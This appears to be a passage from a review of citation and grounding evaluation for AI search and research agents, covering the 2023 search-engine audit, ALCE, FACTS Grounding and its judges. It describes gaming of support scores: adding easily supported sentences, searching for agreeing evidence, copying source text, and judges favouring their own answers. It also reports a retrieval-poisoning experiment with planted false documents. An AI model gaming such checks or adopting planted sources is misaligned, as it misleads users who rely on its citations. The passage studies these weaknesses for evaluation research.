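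Other recent systems let the editor delete text. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and links them in a graph to supporting and contradicting evidence. It uses the graph to estimate the probability that each claim is true, then corrects claims that are probably false and flags undecided ones for removal. The editing agent's instructions in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) also allow it to rewrite a sentence, replace its citation or remove it. An entailment model then checks the citations.

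FactCorrector raised the share of supported claims by an average of 0.21 on its developers' own benchmark. However, the program that measured this improvement also guided the corrections, and systems that choose their citations by AutoAIS have the same problem. In a user study on 30 answers, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones.

Users seem to value preservation. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), 25 people gave RARR's corrections an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for CoVe, which changes the style more freely. The comparison covered only ten examples.

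Newer research agents, which search the web and write long reports, still struggle to preserve good text when they revise. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five of these agents to revise reports in response to feedback. The agents made more than 90% of the requested content changes but damaged 16–28% of the material the earlier drafts had covered. The citation accuracy of OpenAI's agent fell by 9 to 20 points even when the feedback concerned only formatting.

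Misleading evidence, which caused the MeTV error, also remains a problem. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the sources available to DeerFlow, an open-source research agent. Depending on the language model, 60–76% of its reports adopted the conclusion. When a second agent checked and corrected each report claim by claim, the rate fell to 20–58%. The checker searched the same collection, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them. Yet the team had kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading when checking them individually.

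## Citation audits, grounding benchmarks and what a support score omits

By early 2023 several companies offered search engines that wrote an answer and cited web pages for it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used the AIS test to audit four of them: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat.

### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

The three Stanford researchers put 1,450 queries to each engine in February and March 2023. The queries included real Google searches, questions newly posted on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet cite sources within their answers.

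The audit's first measure, citation recall, is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Liu and colleagues counted each sentence as one statement. Annotators applied the "according to" test to the sentence and all of its cited pages together, and a sentence with no citation failed. Every claim about the outside world needed a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact obvious to one reader may be new to another.

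An engine could get perfect recall by citing every page on the internet for every sentence. The second measure, citation precision, guards against this by measuring the share of citations that support their sentence. Annotators graded each citation as full, partial or no support. Full support always counts, but partial support counts only if the sentence's citations together fully support the sentence and none does so alone.

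In a three-sentence answer built around one of the paper's examples, the first sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one page about the heart and another about cholesterol. The second says that cycling is cheap and cites a page that never mentions cost. The third has no citation. Only the first sentence is fully supported, so recall is 1/3. The two health pages together support that sentence, so both count, and precision is 2/3. If the second health page had not mentioned cholesterol, both scores would have been zero, even though the heart page would still have supported half of the sentence.

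The table shows the results for each engine. Annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that the response was helpful and informative.

| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
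| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

On average, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. YouChat often gave no citations, which lowered the first figure considerably. The other three engines averaged 65.0%. The share of fully supported sentences also depended on the question. It was 58.5% for Google searches that a Wikipedia passage could answer, and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which rarely have a ready-made answer online.

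The engines with the most accurate citations tended to get the lowest ratings for usefulness. The correlation was −0.96, but it comes from only four engines, whose usefulness ratings all fall between 4.34 and 4.62. It can't show that accurate citation makes answers less useful in general.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest in wording to the pages they cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. The pages supported those sentences, so the citations were accurate even though the answer did not address the question. AIS also does not measure whether an answer addresses the question.

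These numbers are for products as they were in March 2023 and are a poor guide to how well current search tools cite, though the two measures have stayed relevant longer than the results.

### Automating the audit with ALCE

Later in 2023 a Princeton group automated both measures. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE from 3,000 questions, with the entailment model from *TRUE* in place of human annotators. (The lead author, Tianyu Gao, is not the Gao who led the work on RARR.)

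To score recall, ALCE joins all the passages a sentence cites and checks whether they entail the sentence. It can therefore give credit when two passages support a sentence only in combination, which the AutoAIS formula can't do. To score precision, ALCE checks each citation and fails it if its passage alone does not entail the sentence but the other cited passages together do. If all the cited passages together don't entail the sentence, every citation fails.

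The entailment model outputs only yes or no, so ALCE has no equivalent of the "partial" grade, and its developers acknowledge that the precision score misses partial support. They also found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness separately. On its Reddit questions, about half the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support.

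### Partial support

Suppose a system writes a ten-sentence answer, and its sources support nine of the sentences. The answer scores 0 if annotators judge it as a whole, as in the original AIS study, and 90% if the score is averaged over sentences, as in the RARR study.

Whole-answer scoring is coarse, and it also penalizes length. If each sentence a model writes has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, 77% of its five-sentence answers will pass but only 36% of its twenty-sentence answers. A developer comparing a terse model with a talkative one could easily mistake this effect of length for a difference in accuracy.

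Averaging over sentences hides how the errors are spread. Ten answers of ten sentences each might average 90% because every answer contains one unsupported sentence, or because nine answers are fully supported and one is entirely unsupported. Scoring whole answers would give 0% in the first case and 90% in the second. Averaging also gives every sentence the same weight. In an answer about a medicine, nine supported sentences about its history count nine times as much as one unsupported sentence about the dose. A system can also raise its score by adding sentences that are easy to support. Ten of these would lift a ten-sentence answer from 90% to 95% while leaving the unsupported sentence in place.

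Rashkin and colleagues leave the choice between the strict score and the average to whoever uses the test, and note that judging the whole output avoids splitting it into sentences. The strict score seems better suited to a legal summary that someone will rely on without checking. A developer who wants to know whether this week's model is slightly better than last week's will learn more from the average.

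Even a single sentence can be too large a unit for attribution. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer stating, in one sentence, that consumers deserve to know what they are eating and that mandatory labels on genetically modified food could reduce confusion and distrust. An NBC News page supports the first claim and a page from the health news site STAT supports the second. The sentence is fully supported, but a reader who doubts only the first claim has to look through both pages.

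Their alternative lets the reader highlight the words in question. A language model rewrites the highlighted words as a standalone statement, replacing "they" with "consumers", much like an explicature. The system then finds the parts of the sources that support that statement alone. This greatly shortened the text a reader had to check, but the tested systems still struggled to find the right support for the rewritten statements.

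Sentences are a popular unit for scoring mainly because they are easy to count. Liu and colleagues considered scoring individual claims but found no clear linguistic definition of a single claim.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark scores each response as a whole, testing whether a model can answer from a supplied document without adding anything to it. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark on 17 December, and Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) described it in detail a month later in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. They define a fully grounded response as one with the highest degree of faithfulness to its context, and take their definition of faithfulness from Rashkin and colleagues. Gaurav Singh Tomar and Dipanjan Das worked on both papers, and a third AIS author, Slav Petrov, was one of the two people who proposed the leaderboard.

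The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, of which 859 are private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Each prompt consists of a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents come from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and average 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a maximum of 32,000. The prompt writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. This also excludes many of the cases hardest to judge under AIS, such as adding up the running times of three films.

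Language-model judges check whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support, and a response with even one unsupported claim fails. A model could pass this check easily by being vague, so the judges also check whether the response addresses the request. For example, asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The company's report supports this reply, but the benchmark counts it as a failure because it doesn't explain the fall. In the benchmark's first version, a response failed this second check only if all three judges rejected it. The second check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

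The three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used models from different companies because each model tended to rate its own responses higher, by about 3% on average. The judges also differed in strictness. On the private prompts, before the check for vague responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 89.8% of its own responses, while GPT-4o passed only 73.2% of them. The final score is the average across the judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental had the highest score at launch, 83.6%.

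### How good the judges are

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version. Its authors include Tomar, Das and Petrov. The benchmark's prompts stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three earlier judges, and the judging prompt changed slightly.

The team chose the judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with human labels on 320 responses. The published rates imply that people labelled 252 of these as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The table shows how many responses in each group each judge flagged as ungrounded, calculated from the same rates, for the old judges with the old prompt and the new judges with the new prompt.

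| Judge | Version | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the candidates, 80.9%, although it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A judge that marked every response as grounded would have scored 78.8%, because most of them were. The team therefore chose by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses.

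The new judges detect far more ungrounded responses than the old ones, but they are still unreliable on individual responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed just over half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 detected about two-thirds, but 69 of the 115 responses it flagged were grounded according to the human labels.

As with AutoAIS, the two kinds of error partly cancel in an overall score. On these 320 responses, the two judges' average pass rate would be 70.3%, compared with 78.8% for the human labels. If the same holds for the full benchmark, its scores are somewhat too low, even though the judges pass many ungrounded responses.

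The first scores under version 2 were lower than those at the original launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. The judges had changed, so the fall from 83.6% is not evidence that models became worse at grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judged all the responses, including their own, which may have raised their scores slightly.

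Those scores are now a year old. More recent reports tend to give the average of all four FACTS benchmarks, which also test image questions, recall of facts, and web search. In March 2026 a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on that average, with 67.71%.

The average is a poor substitute for the grounding score because a model can be much better at one ability than another. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding but 30.7% on recalling facts from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on recall (57.1%) than on grounding (36.2%).

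### Whether the source is right

In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues specify that a model must not use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. A response that silently corrected a mistake in the document would therefore fail.

AIS also does not assess source quality. Rashkin and colleagues assume that a system may handle this separately by selecting trustworthy sources. That approach is reasonable when someone has chosen the documents carefully, but it is harder to rely on when a system searches the open web for support.

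An example from RARR shows how the choice of search query can affect whether a claim appears supported. A passage stated that Georgia is called the Peach State but that California produces the most peaches. Gao and colleagues searched with the sentence itself and found an article that repeated the claim about California. When they searched with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

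Each article supports a different answer, and either answer would pass AIS if it cited the article that supports it. Gao and colleagues treat the older article as out of date and conclude that attribution alone cannot measure correctness. But the newer article could be the mistaken one, and it would take production figures to determine which is right.

The example also suggests that a system can improve its score by searching for evidence that agrees with its answer. PaLM's unedited answers to Natural Questions scored 49.1 on AutoAIS when the search queries were sentences from the answers, and 45.6 when they were neutral questions. The corresponding scores on StrategyQA were 43.7 and 37.6. Searching with sentences may have found more relevant pages in some cases, but Gao and colleagues warn that it also encourages confirmation bias.

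Deliberate deception is even harder to catch. In the experiment with planted documents described earlier, a report would have passed AIS if it cited one of those documents and accurately repeated its false conclusion.

The usual defence of attribution is that a named source lets readers judge for themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that citations let users check where a statement comes from and decide whether to trust it, which they consider more practical than having an evaluator rule on what is true. Rashkin and colleagues make the narrower claim that sources help users and designers see how well the evidence supports what a system states. Gao and colleagues also leave the judgment to the user and point out that RARR can limit its search to a collection the user trusts, but they add that even an encyclopedia contains errors and biases.

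This defence works only if people open the links. Liu and colleagues concede that users may not, especially when an answer sounds confident and helpful. Their paid annotators took about four minutes to rate each response that had citations, judging how it read and whether the cited pages supported it, but not whether the pages were correct.
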